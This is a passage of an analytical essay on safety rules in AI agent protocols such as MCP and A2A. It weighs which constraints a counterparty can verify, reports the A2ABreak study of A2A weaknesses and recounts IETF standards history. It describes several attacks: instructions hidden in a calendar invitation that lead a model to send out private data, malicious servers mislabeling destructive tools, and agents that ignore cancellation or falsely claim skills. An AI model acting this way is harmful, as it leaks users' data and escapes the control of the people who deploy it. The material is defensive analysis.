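Products could ignore the IPsec rule and still connect to everyone else, but products that ignore QUIC's encryption rule can't. Limits on AI agents are often more like the IPsec rule. A seller's server can verify that an order arrived encrypted and was signed with the right key, but it can't check whether a person approved the purchase.

### Who can check a safety constraint

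The other side can verify some constraints itself. Suppose a bank issues a token that lets an agent spend up to $200. The bank adds up the payments made with the token and refuses any that would exceed the limit, so the cap holds even if the agent malfunctions. A seller can also verify a signed approval if nobody but the user can produce the signature, for example because the key is on a phone that requires a fingerprint to sign. If the agent's own software holds the key, a valid signature proves only that the software signed.

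Other constraints work only inside the program that runs the agent. For example, an AI application can show a confirmation prompt and refuse to act until the user clicks "yes". An application without the prompt could send exactly the same request, so a remote server, which receives only the request, can't check whether the prompt appeared. A tester with a copy of the application can check this.

Other constraints govern behavior that outsiders can't observe. The company behind a travel agent may promise to delete a passport number after the booking, but the customer can't search its computers for a copy. Messages between the two agents can't show whether the company deleted the number, though an audit might.

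The design often decides which of these situations applies. The same $200 cap can be in any of three places:

| Where the cap is | Who can tell whether the agent keeps to it | What happens if the agent's software ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| In a payment token | The bank | The bank refuses the payment |
| In the settings of the user's AI application | The application and its user | The seller receives an ordinary order |
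| In a remote agent's promise about what it will spend on suppliers | The remote agent's operator | The client may never find out |

Moving the spending cap from the application to the bank would protect the user more than changing a SHOULD to a MUST. But a bank can only limit the amount, and it doesn't know whether the user wanted an aisle seat or wanted to fly at all.

### Human approval in MCP

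Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person SHOULD always be able to stop the AI model from using a tool. Applications SHOULD show users which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. They SHOULD also show what information a tool is about to receive, so that the user can stop private data from leaving. The protocol doesn't require any particular way of doing these things. Servers have firmer rules and MUST validate what a tool receives, control access to it and limit how often clients call it.

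An application can conform to the Model Context Protocol without ever asking its user for consent before invoking a tool. The protocol's overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and under the overview's own rules, requirement words have their special meaning only in capitals.

A capital MUST would make an application that never asks a person for approval non-conforming, but servers still couldn't detect the violation. A request to use a tool contains the tool's name, its inputs and some details about the client, with no evidence that a person was involved. MCP's designers could add a field for approval, but the client's software would fill it in, so an application that never asks anybody could send "approved" just as a careful one could.

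A rule that users MUST confirm every action would also prohibit agents that work unattended. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to restrict agents with sandboxes. If MCP adopted such a rule, some of these developers would probably ignore it or have their software approve every prompt automatically.

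Under the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, a server can also ask for confirmation by answering a request with a question, such as "Delete 3 files?". The client then repeats the request with the user's answer. The release also requires that servers ask these questions only while handling a client's request, which was previously a recommendation. This rule is easy to enforce because the question arrives as a reply to something the client sent. But the server can't verify whether a person or the AI model answered.

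### Labels that describe a tool's risk

MCP servers can attach labels called annotations to their tools. Since March 2025, four of these have described risk: whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes could destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a server leaves them out, the client should assume the riskiest value for each. An application might let the model use a read-only tool freely but ask the user before it runs a destructive one.

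A malicious server could annotate a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. MCP clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

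No server can check whether a client follows this MUST either. But a client that relies on false labels puts its own user at risk, which gives its developer a reason to comply. An unverifiable rule is more likely to work when it protects the party that has to follow it. Even so, Model Context Protocol reports that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, so an attacker may only have to persuade someone to install a malicious server.

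An application can trust a server's warnings more safely than its reassurances. If an unknown server labels its tool destructive, the application loses little by asking the user first. If the application skips the question because the label says "read-only", the user could lose files when the label is false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page from the documentation of MCP's C# development kit, doesn't distinguish between these cases and advises clients never to base decisions about tools on an untrusted server's annotations.

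Honest labels also have limits, because each one describes a single tool. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation, and the model might follow them and send private data to the attacker. The calendar, file and messaging tools may come from three different servers. Each server has information only about its own tools, but the application has access to the full set and can prompt the user for approval when the combination becomes dangerous.

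MCP's maintainers suggest asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a protection depends on the annotation being true, that protection belongs in something that can enforce it, such as the authorization system, a sandbox or a gateway that blocks forbidden actions.

### Cancelling a task

An A2A client can ask a remote agent to cancel a task. Under the A2A specification, the agent will try, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or may have reached a stage where the agent doesn't support cancellation. Some of these failures are unavoidable. For example, an agent can't stop a flight booking that the airline has already confirmed.

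Similarly, in MCP's optional extension for long tasks, a server has to acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelTaskRequestParams*, also from the C# kit's documentation.

An A2A client can check whether an agent replies and what status it reports, but not whether the work has stopped, because the protocol deliberately lets agents keep their internal operations private. If updates stop, the agent may have stopped working or only stopped reporting.

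A stricter rule could require an agent to start no new actions after a cancellation and to list those it has already taken. That would tell honest developers what to build, but a client would still have to trust that the agent had complied. Withdrawing the agent's powers is more reliable. If the bank cancels the payment token, the agent can't spend any more with it, even if it ignores the request to stop. Withdrawing powers doesn't take back information the agent already has, though.

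### Do Not Track and the evil bit

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent each website a request not to track the user, which the site could ignore just as easily. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, formed a working group in September 2011 to develop it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the signal as a way to express a preference and gives sites a way to reply whether they honour it.

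W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that all the major browsers had implemented the basic signal, so browser support was not the main obstacle. But the group closed in January 2019, and its closing notice, reproduced by the news site LWN, said there had "not been sufficient deployment" of its work to continue. While members were discussing how to explain this, Wendy Seltzer of the W3C suggested that too few sites had been willing to adopt Do Not Track.

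Requiring every browser to send the Do Not Track signal would have changed little, because the signal only worked if sites acted on it. Many sites earned money from advertising based on tracking, and a browser couldn't see what a site recorded on its own computers. Browsers could, however, block requests to known tracking companies without those companies' cooperation.

Do Not Track was an honest message that recipients could ignore. A protocol may also depend on a message that the sender can falsify. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a well-known joke that the IETF published on 1 April, proposed such a message to address a real problem. Firewalls struggle to distinguish malicious traffic from traffic that is merely unusual, so every packet would carry an "evil bit", set to 1 if the packet was part of an attack and 0 if it was harmless. The scheme relied on attackers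 to label their own attacks, which a MUST in the specification could not have forced them to do.

An approval field in an MCP request would have the same weakness as the evil bit, because the sender can set it falsely. A read-only label from an unknown server has this weakness too. A cancellation request is more like Do Not Track, because the receiver can ignore it. These signals may still be useful between parties that trust each other or want the same thing. Many mistakes come from non-malicious software, and a clear signal can prevent some of them.

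### How A2ABreak tested A2A's rules

Lotfi and colleagues asked what an attacker could still do if every party obeyed each MUST and SHOULD in A2A and turned on every optional safeguard, including signatures on Agent Cards. They counted something as a weakness only if it defeated a security goal stated in the specification and no existing rule, however weak, prevented it.

Their tool, A2ABreak, uses AI models in three stages, with people checking the results between stages:

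1. It extracts definitions and rules from the text of A2A version 1.0 and checks each against the original. This produced 929 statements.
2. It takes the 283 statements that describe how an interaction moves from one state to another, such as from working on a task to completing it. It combines these into a single model, which had 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. It searches the model for ways to defeat a security goal, then tries to disprove each one by looking for a rule that would prevent it.

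Five searches produced 17 different candidates, and the tool's own checks rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found that one was a duplicate, and rejected four because A2A's existing rules already prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, the tool's precision was 73.3% (11 out of 15).

| Stage of the interaction | Confirmed weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills it claims. The rules on which signing keys to trust have a gap. |
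| Starting a task | One client can enter another's shared context. |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can continue after a client loses access. Results sent in pieces lack adequate protection against changes. Simultaneous requests can get around a check. Nobody verifies the address for notifications. |
| Pausing for input or authorization | An agent can gain wider permissions than it should have. Identity gets lost between agents. Agents can wait for each other in a circle. A paused task has no time limit. |

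The formal model seems to have been essential. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it suggested nine attacks in two attempts, and existing rules or other checks ruled out all nine. A complete run of A2ABreak cost about $41, so A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis whenever they change the specification.

The precision figure of 73.3% depends on the judgement of the researchers who built the tool, since no outside experts reviewed the findings. The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a tool finds. Together, the two figures imply a recall of 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so that recall can cover only the candidates the tool produced.

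A2ABreak may well have missed some weaknesses. When the researchers tried its first two stages on 14 other protocols that already had reference models, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, and a weakness could depend on a missed transition. The study also examined the specification rather than real products, some of which may have extra protections that A2A doesn't require.

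### Three protections that A2A lacks

Lotfi and colleagues describe three of the weaknesses in detail and propose a remedy for each.

**Ownership of shared context.** An A2A client can group related tasks under one context, so that a remote agent remembers earlier preferences and approvals. A2A requires the agent to control access to each task, but doesn't require the same for the context. Another authenticated client that knows the context's identifier may be able to learn from the first client's history or add misleading information to it. Under the proposed remedy, the server would record who created each context and reject anyone the owner hasn't authorised. A tester could check this from outside the server with two accounts.

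Each A2A agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. In the flight-booking example, suppose the travel agent passes part of the task to a third agent, which asks for access to the user's hotel account. When the request reaches the user, it appears to come from the assistant, and nothing in it identifies the third agent. A dishonest agent in the middle could also keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of who started the task and who passed it on. They also propose tying each credential to its intended recipient, so that an agent in the middle couldn't use it.

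A signature on an Agent Card can confirm who published the card but not whether the agent can do what the card claims. An agent could falsely claim to be good at medical billing, receive patient records and return invented results. The proposed remedy is for an independent organisation to sign a statement about the agent's skills. Agents could choose whether to get one, but clients would have to check for a valid statement before delegating a sensitive task. Agents without one could still do other work.

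The researchers built mathematical models of all three weaknesses and checked them by computer. In each model, the intended security rule could be violated under A2A's current protections but held once the proposed protection was added. The researchers reported the context and identity problems to A2A's maintainers, whose technical steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

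### Stricter wording and new mechanisms

Stricter wording alone would not remove any of the 11 weaknesses. For example, no existing rule covers whether a server should check who owns a context, so there is no wording to make stricter.

But the study can't measure the benefit of stricter wording elsewhere, because it excluded every problem that an optional safeguard would have solved, such as a forged card that a signature check would catch. The excluded problems may be the more common ones in practice, if the unsigned cards in Pico's small survey are typical.

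The study by Lotfi and colleagues supports adding new mandatory mechanisms. A record of identity is useful only if every agent passes it on, because if one agent drops it, the agents further along the chain never receive it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want this protection built into the protocol instead of left to each developer. Their three remedies also avoid the evil bit's weakness, because they rely on a server's own records or on signatures that the recipient can verify.

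But these mechanisms can't make an agent behave well. An agent with a genuine identity, proven skills and proper permission can still copy the data it receives. The statement about skills would not cover what the agent does while running. New requirements could also shut out existing agents, and Lotfi and colleagues leave compatibility with current development kits to future work. If A2A made exceptions for older agents, clients would again have to decide whether a missing protection meant an older agent or an attack.

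### Liability for breaking a rule

Supporters of a mandatory rule can reply that it may be worth having even if nobody can verify compliance at the time. After an agent spends a customer's money without permission, a court or an insurer has to decide who was at fault. If the protocol required human approval, a company that skipped it would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably. If approval were only a SHOULD, the company could argue that it had a valid reason for skipping it.

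Do Not Track had a voluntary version of this idea. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) defines a set of practices to which a website "may claim adherence". A site that claimed adherence but tracked people anyway could be accused of deceiving its users, but a site could avoid that risk by making no claim. A mandatory rule makes the risk harder to avoid. If a contract requires a product to conform to A2A, the supplier has promised to follow every MUST in the specification.

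The law can also give recipients a reason to honour a signal they would otherwise ignore. Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal, sends websites the user's request not to sell or share their data. It is technically no harder to ignore than Do Not Track, but California requires many businesses to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, who had accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

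How well liability deters violations depends on the chance of getting caught. If a seller can earn $10,000 by skipping approvals and has a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than $200,000. Small companies may be unable to pay that much, and a publisher in another country may be impossible to hold liable. Liability also comes after the damage, and a penalty can't restore a file if an agent has deleted the only copy.

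Rules that the other side can verify make it easier to prove who broke the rules it can't verify. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that if MCP servers forwarded tokens meant for other services, investigators would find it harder to tell which client had done what. MCP's ban on this practice therefore helps investigators and blocks some attacks. Similarly, identity records that follow a task from agent to agent could show which company received an instruction to stop.

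IETF participants disagree about whether rules on an agent's behaviour belong in a protocol, but a protocol could at least require evidence about that behaviour, such as a signed record of the action, amount and time of each approval. A seller still couldn't tell whether a person had read the request, but a company that signed records of approvals nobody gave would be creating evidence against itself.

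## How weak options are retired, and who could retire them for agents

A standards body retires an old version of a protocol by publishing a document that forbids its use. The IETF has done this for four versions of SSL and TLS.

| Version | Released | Successor released | IETF ban | Years from release to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 1996 | 2011 | 16 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 1999 | 2015 | 19 |
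| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2006 | 2021 | 22 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2008 | 2021 | 15 |

The IETF banned each old version 13 to 16 years after a better one appeared. It has no power to switch off anyone's server, and browser makers had begun to drop each version before the IETF banned it.

### What forced each ban

Microsoft and Mozilla turned off SSL 2.0 by default in the browsers they released in 2006. In March 2011, the IETF published RFC 6176, which forbids clients to offer SSL 2.0 and servers to negotiate it. To support old clients, servers could still accept an opening message in the SSL 2.0 format if the connection then used a newer version. Many servers still supported SSL 2.0 when researchers published the DROWN attack in 2016. Browsers had stopped using it, so leaving it on caused no failures that might have prompted operators to remove it.

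SSL 3.0 was retired much faster after the POODLE attack appeared in October 2014, and the IETF banned it eight months later. SSL 3.0 offered only block ciphers and RC4. POODLE broke the block ciphers, and the IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS in February 2015, which left operators no safe way to configure SSL 3.0.

TLS 1.0 and 1.1 relied on ageing hash functions and could not use the newer ciphers that encrypt data and detect changes in one operation. No single attack led to their retirement, and card companies and browser makers set the deadlines for dropping them.

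The card companies acted through the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for businesses that handle card payments. In April 2015 the council ruled that SSL and "early TLS", mainly TLS 1.0, no longer counted as strong cryptography, and it gave businesses until 30 June 2016 to replace them. In December 2015, after merchants and banks described practical difficulties, it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Payment terminals could keep using the old versions if their operators showed that known attacks did not work against the terminals. Merchants had a strong reason to comply because their contracts for accepting cards require them to follow the council's rules.

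In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced on the same day that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. They had measured how much would break, with Google reporting that 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections used the two versions and Apple putting Safari's share below 0.4%. Acting together also meant that no company risked losing users by being the first to reject old sites.

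The schedule still slipped. Mozilla disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2020, then restored them because some government websites with information about COVID-19 needed them. Google and Microsoft postponed their own changes. Firefox and Chrome disabled the old versions that summer, and the IETF banned them in March 2021 with RFC 8996. RFC 8996 also updated dozens of other standards that still referred to them.

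TLS 1.2, published in 2008, is still in use. The IETF's TLS group has agreed to add almost nothing to it except urgent security fixes, so operators who want key exchange that resists quantum computers will have to move to TLS 1.3. This gives them a reason to move before anyone sets a date for retiring TLS 1.2.

### What the IETF wrote down afterwards

The IETF keeps its current advice on configuring TLS under a permanent label, BCP 195 (BCP stands for Best Current Practice). Authors of other standards can cite the label, and their readers will find the newest advice when the documents behind it change. BCP 195 now consists of the 2021 ban and RFC 9325, which Yaron Sheffer, Peter Saint-Andre and Thomas Fossati published in 2022. RFC 9325 sets these rules, among others:

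- Products MUST NOT negotiate SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 or TLS 1.1.
- Products MUST support TLS 1.2 and SHOULD support TLS 1.3. Those that support both MUST prefer 1.3.
- Products MUST NOT negotiate ciphersuites with less than 112 bits of security, which excludes all export-grade ones.
- Where a protocol lets operators choose between requiring TLS and upgrading from plain text, they SHOULD require it.

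Clients also MUST NOT fall back from TLS 1.2 to an earlier version. Those clients therefore do not need the retry signal that the IETF introduced after POODLE.

In 1980 Jon Postel advised programmers to be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In RFC 9413, written for the Internet Architecture Board in 2023, Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue that this advice does harm over time. Suppose a popular server mishandles a message and clients work around the error. The server's developer gets no complaints and never fixes it. New clients must then copy the workaround, and eventually the error becomes part of the protocol in practice. The browser retries that helped make POODLE possible were a workaround of this kind.

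Thomson and Schinazi recommend that a program stop with an error when the other side breaks the protocol's rules, so that the other side's developer learns of the fault. They acknowledge that this works only if enough programs are strict. A client that is strict when nearly all others are tolerant will mostly just lose users. Strictness is easier to introduce in a young protocol, because fewer faulty products depend on other programs tolerating their errors.

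A protocol's designers can retire an old method only if products can still switch to a new one. Thomson and Tommy Pauly explain in RFC 9170 (2021), also written for the Internet Architecture Board, why this ability can disappear. If nobody uses a protocol's extension mechanism for years, developers write software that fails when a new value arrives. This happened to the version number in TLS. Many servers and network devices rejected unfamiliar numbers, so a TLS 1.3 client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old field and lists the versions it supports in an extension.

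Google's David Benjamin developed GREASE to keep such a mechanism working. Clients add meaningless values, chosen at random from a set the IETF has reserved, to their lists of ciphersuites and extensions. A correct server ignores them. A faulty one fails as soon as such a client connects, while its developers are still working on it. Developers of agents could test MCP's and A2A's optional extensions in the same way, though this would show only that a program ignores unknown extensions, not that it handles real ones properly.

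### How ETSI published what the IETF declined

In 2017 a group of engineers proposed a replacement for the RSA key exchange that companies had used to inspect their own traffic. An ordinary TLS 1.3 server picks a new secret number b for each connection, sends g^b mod p, and deletes b afterwards. Under the proposal, the server would reuse b across many connections and give a copy to the company's monitoring equipment. That equipment could then raise the client's recorded g^a to the power b and work out the keys without intervening in the connection.

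Supporters wanted to find faults and detect intruders on networks they owned. Opponents replied that the same method would let anyone who obtained b, including a government or a thief, read all the traffic it protected. A second proposal would have required the client to agree to the monitoring. By the spring of 2018, the IETF's TLS group had discussed both proposals at length but had not reached the consensus needed to adopt either.

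ETSI published its variant that October. It closely follows the first proposal, and an ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to a server that uses it. The server's certificate carries a notice of the monitoring, but a client without support for the variant will not check for it. After the IETF objected to the name eTLS, ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. A public database of software vulnerabilities lists the variant because a single stolen key exposes many past connections.

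The IETF could withhold its approval and object to the use of the TLS name, but it couldn't stop ETSI from publishing the design. ETSI didn't need the browser makers' agreement either, because the design changed only the server. Browser makers would have had more power over a variant that required new client software.

Companies that want weaker rules for agents have several protocols and standards bodies to choose from. RIPE Labs, the publishing site of Europe's internet address registry, lists MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol among the "competing, overlapping protocols" of the past year. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect, but it names six other organisations working on AI standards, including ISO, the OpenID Foundation and the United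 Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU-T. A company that loses an argument in one body may be able to take its proposal to another.

### Who controls MCP and A2A

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which set it up in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Its governing board decides on budgets, membership and which projects to accept, but the projects keep control of their own technical direction. Anyone can submit a written proposal for MCP, and a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. A2A has a technical steering committee, whose original members came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and five other large companies.

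The foundation hosts both protocols, so it could help their maintainers agree on a common date for dropping an old method, as the four browser makers did. It cannot make companies update their products, but it could control who uses the protocols' names. Another part of the Linux Foundation does this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers. Companies may call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a set of tests, and they must keep certifying recent versions. A similar programme for agents could refuse certification to products that still accept a weak option.

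The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a set process for removing features. Its maintainers mark a feature as deprecated, list it in a public registry, and either explain how to replace it or say that no replacement is needed. The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months, though the maintainers can shorten this to ninety days in urgent cases. For example, they deprecated dynamic client registration in the version dated 28 July 2026, so under the normal rule they could remove it as early as 28 July 2027.

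Twelve months is very short by the standards of SSL and TLS, and ninety days is about how long Google took to disable SSL 3.0 in Chrome after POODLE. But these are minimum periods, after which the maintainers may remove a feature or keep it. Browser makers' experience with TLS 1.0 suggests that the maintainers will face pressure to keep a feature if important services still depend on it.

The policy also applies to features of the current specification and does not ban old versions. When the maintainers replace a version, they mark it as Final and stop changing its text. Products may support several versions at once. If MCP drops dynamic client registration in 2027, the November 2025 version will still include it, and a server that uses that version can keep offering it. Clients that can fall back to older versions will be able to connect. The IETF's bans on SSL and early TLS went further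 because they required products to refuse the old versions.

The maintainers could adopt a similar ban, and MCP's design would help operators prepare for it. Each request includes its protocol version, so a hosting company or gateway operator can count the clients still using an old version, as browser makers counted TLS 1.0 connections. Nobody can do this for local servers, whose messages stay on one computer, or for private company networks.

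Whoever sets a date for retiring a weak option, other companies would have to enforce it. Makers of popular AI applications could refuse old protocol versions, and developers of the main libraries could remove the code for them. For agents that buy things, card companies could add requirements to the contracts that merchants already sign. Card companies have an interest in limits that prevent disputed payments, such as spending caps, but less interest in whether an agent can delete someone's files.

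### NIST's initiative

NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three kinds of work:

- help industry develop standards for agents, and support US leadership in international standards bodies
- support open-source protocols and the communities that maintain them
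- fund and carry out research on the security and identity of agents

The agency asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorization by 2 April, and planned to begin meeting with particular industries in April.

None of this gives NIST authority to ban an option from MCP or A2A, and the announcement repeatedly describes the standards as industry-led. NIST has more influence over what the US government uses. Its 2019 guidelines on TLS required federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by 1 January 2024, so suppliers that wanted federal business had to offer it. NIST could similarly publish an agent profile for federal agencies that turns some of MCP's and A2A's recommendations into requirements.

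### The IETF meeting of July 2026

The IETF's work on agent protocols began with an informal meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which 125 people attended in person and about as many online. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), one of the meeting's two organisers asks how agents from different companies should find each other, share information and keep "humans in the loop", and whether standard requests for approval would tire users out.

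On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a formal session in Vienna on whether to create a working group called agentproto. Engineers from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile presented the case for it. Krishnan (2026) had predicted 200 participants when requesting the session in *Agent Communication Protocols*, and the IETF attendance list has 368.

The draft charter in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) proposed a protocol for long-lasting sessions in which agents and tools exchange text, audio, video and data, and a framework showing how it would fit with existing protocols for identity, permissions and transport. The group would also study use cases and look for gaps in protocols such as MCP and A2A. It would leave changes to OAuth to the IETF's OAuth group, and the chairs told participants that they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them.

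At the end, the chairs asked for shows of hands. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft, gives the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
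| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These votes were not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on a mailing list. Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group, and about the same share thought its scope was wrong. These results are compatible because many speakers wanted a group with different or narrower work. Ted Hardie suggested focusing on how context passes between organisations. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new functions that agents need. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, cautioned that people might have answered "no" because the scope was incomplete.

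The last two rows matter more for whether products would use the result. More than three times as many people were willing to work on the documents as to implement the protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their products on a new IETF protocol when they already handle sessions and context at scale. MCP removed its own sessions in a release five days later. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Another proponent said that someone from MCP had already suggested a change to the charter.

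### The dispute over behavioural security

The draft charter excluded standardising agents' behaviour and decision-making. It also excluded "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating (producing false information), but with an exception: "mitigating the impact of hallucinations via protocol-level user confirmation is in scope". The framework was also supposed to provide a way to request confirmation before an agent acts, and to describe what evidence of that confirmation agents need.

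Altanai Bisht objected to a blanket exclusion of behavioural security. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls, but did not expect the IETF to solve deepfakes. Suresh Krishnan, another proponent, expected the OAuth group to handle rules about what an agent is authorised to do.

The charter's division makes sense for hallucinations, since a message format can't make a model more accurate. The division is less clear for limits on what an agent does. The exception would let the group define a request for approval and perhaps a signed answer. A spending cap might count as authorization and go to the OAuth group, while a duty to stop when told might belong to the session protocol or to neither group. If each group assumes a constraint is another's job, it could stay optional because nobody has written a rule for it.

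Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the 2021 ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1, thought the authorization information that agents would pass around was very complicated. Nobody had shown that it could be handled safely, so he suggested waiting for a working example and then filling the gaps. In the meantime, though, developers will build products on whatever exists. Standardising too early is also risky, because the IETF could choose the wrong framework, and Grace Rachmany asked how quickly it could change course if it did. The table at the start of this section gives little reason to expect a quick correction once products depend on a framework.

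### The November meeting

The IETF met again in San Francisco in November 2026 and held several sessions on agents. A new session, AUDIT, considered how to trace what agents do and on whose authority, which overlaps with what Bisht had asked for. Its agenda lists agentproto as related work but doesn't give its status, so it is unclear from the agenda whether the IETF had approved a charter by then. AUDIT was exploratory, and its agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions.

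In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes the identity discussions that week and considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But records that track an agent across services could reveal a great deal about its user. A list of visited airline websites reveals much less than an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out.

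Designers could reduce this risk by limiting what each service receives. As Flanagan points out, a service can often check that an agent has permission to act without learning who granted that permission. Limiting disclosure in this way would make an audit rule easier to accept, but investigators would still need a way to find the responsible person after a serious failure. If a mandatory rule requires too much disclosure, every conforming product will have the same privacy problem, and the rule may be as hard to withdraw as an old version of TLS.
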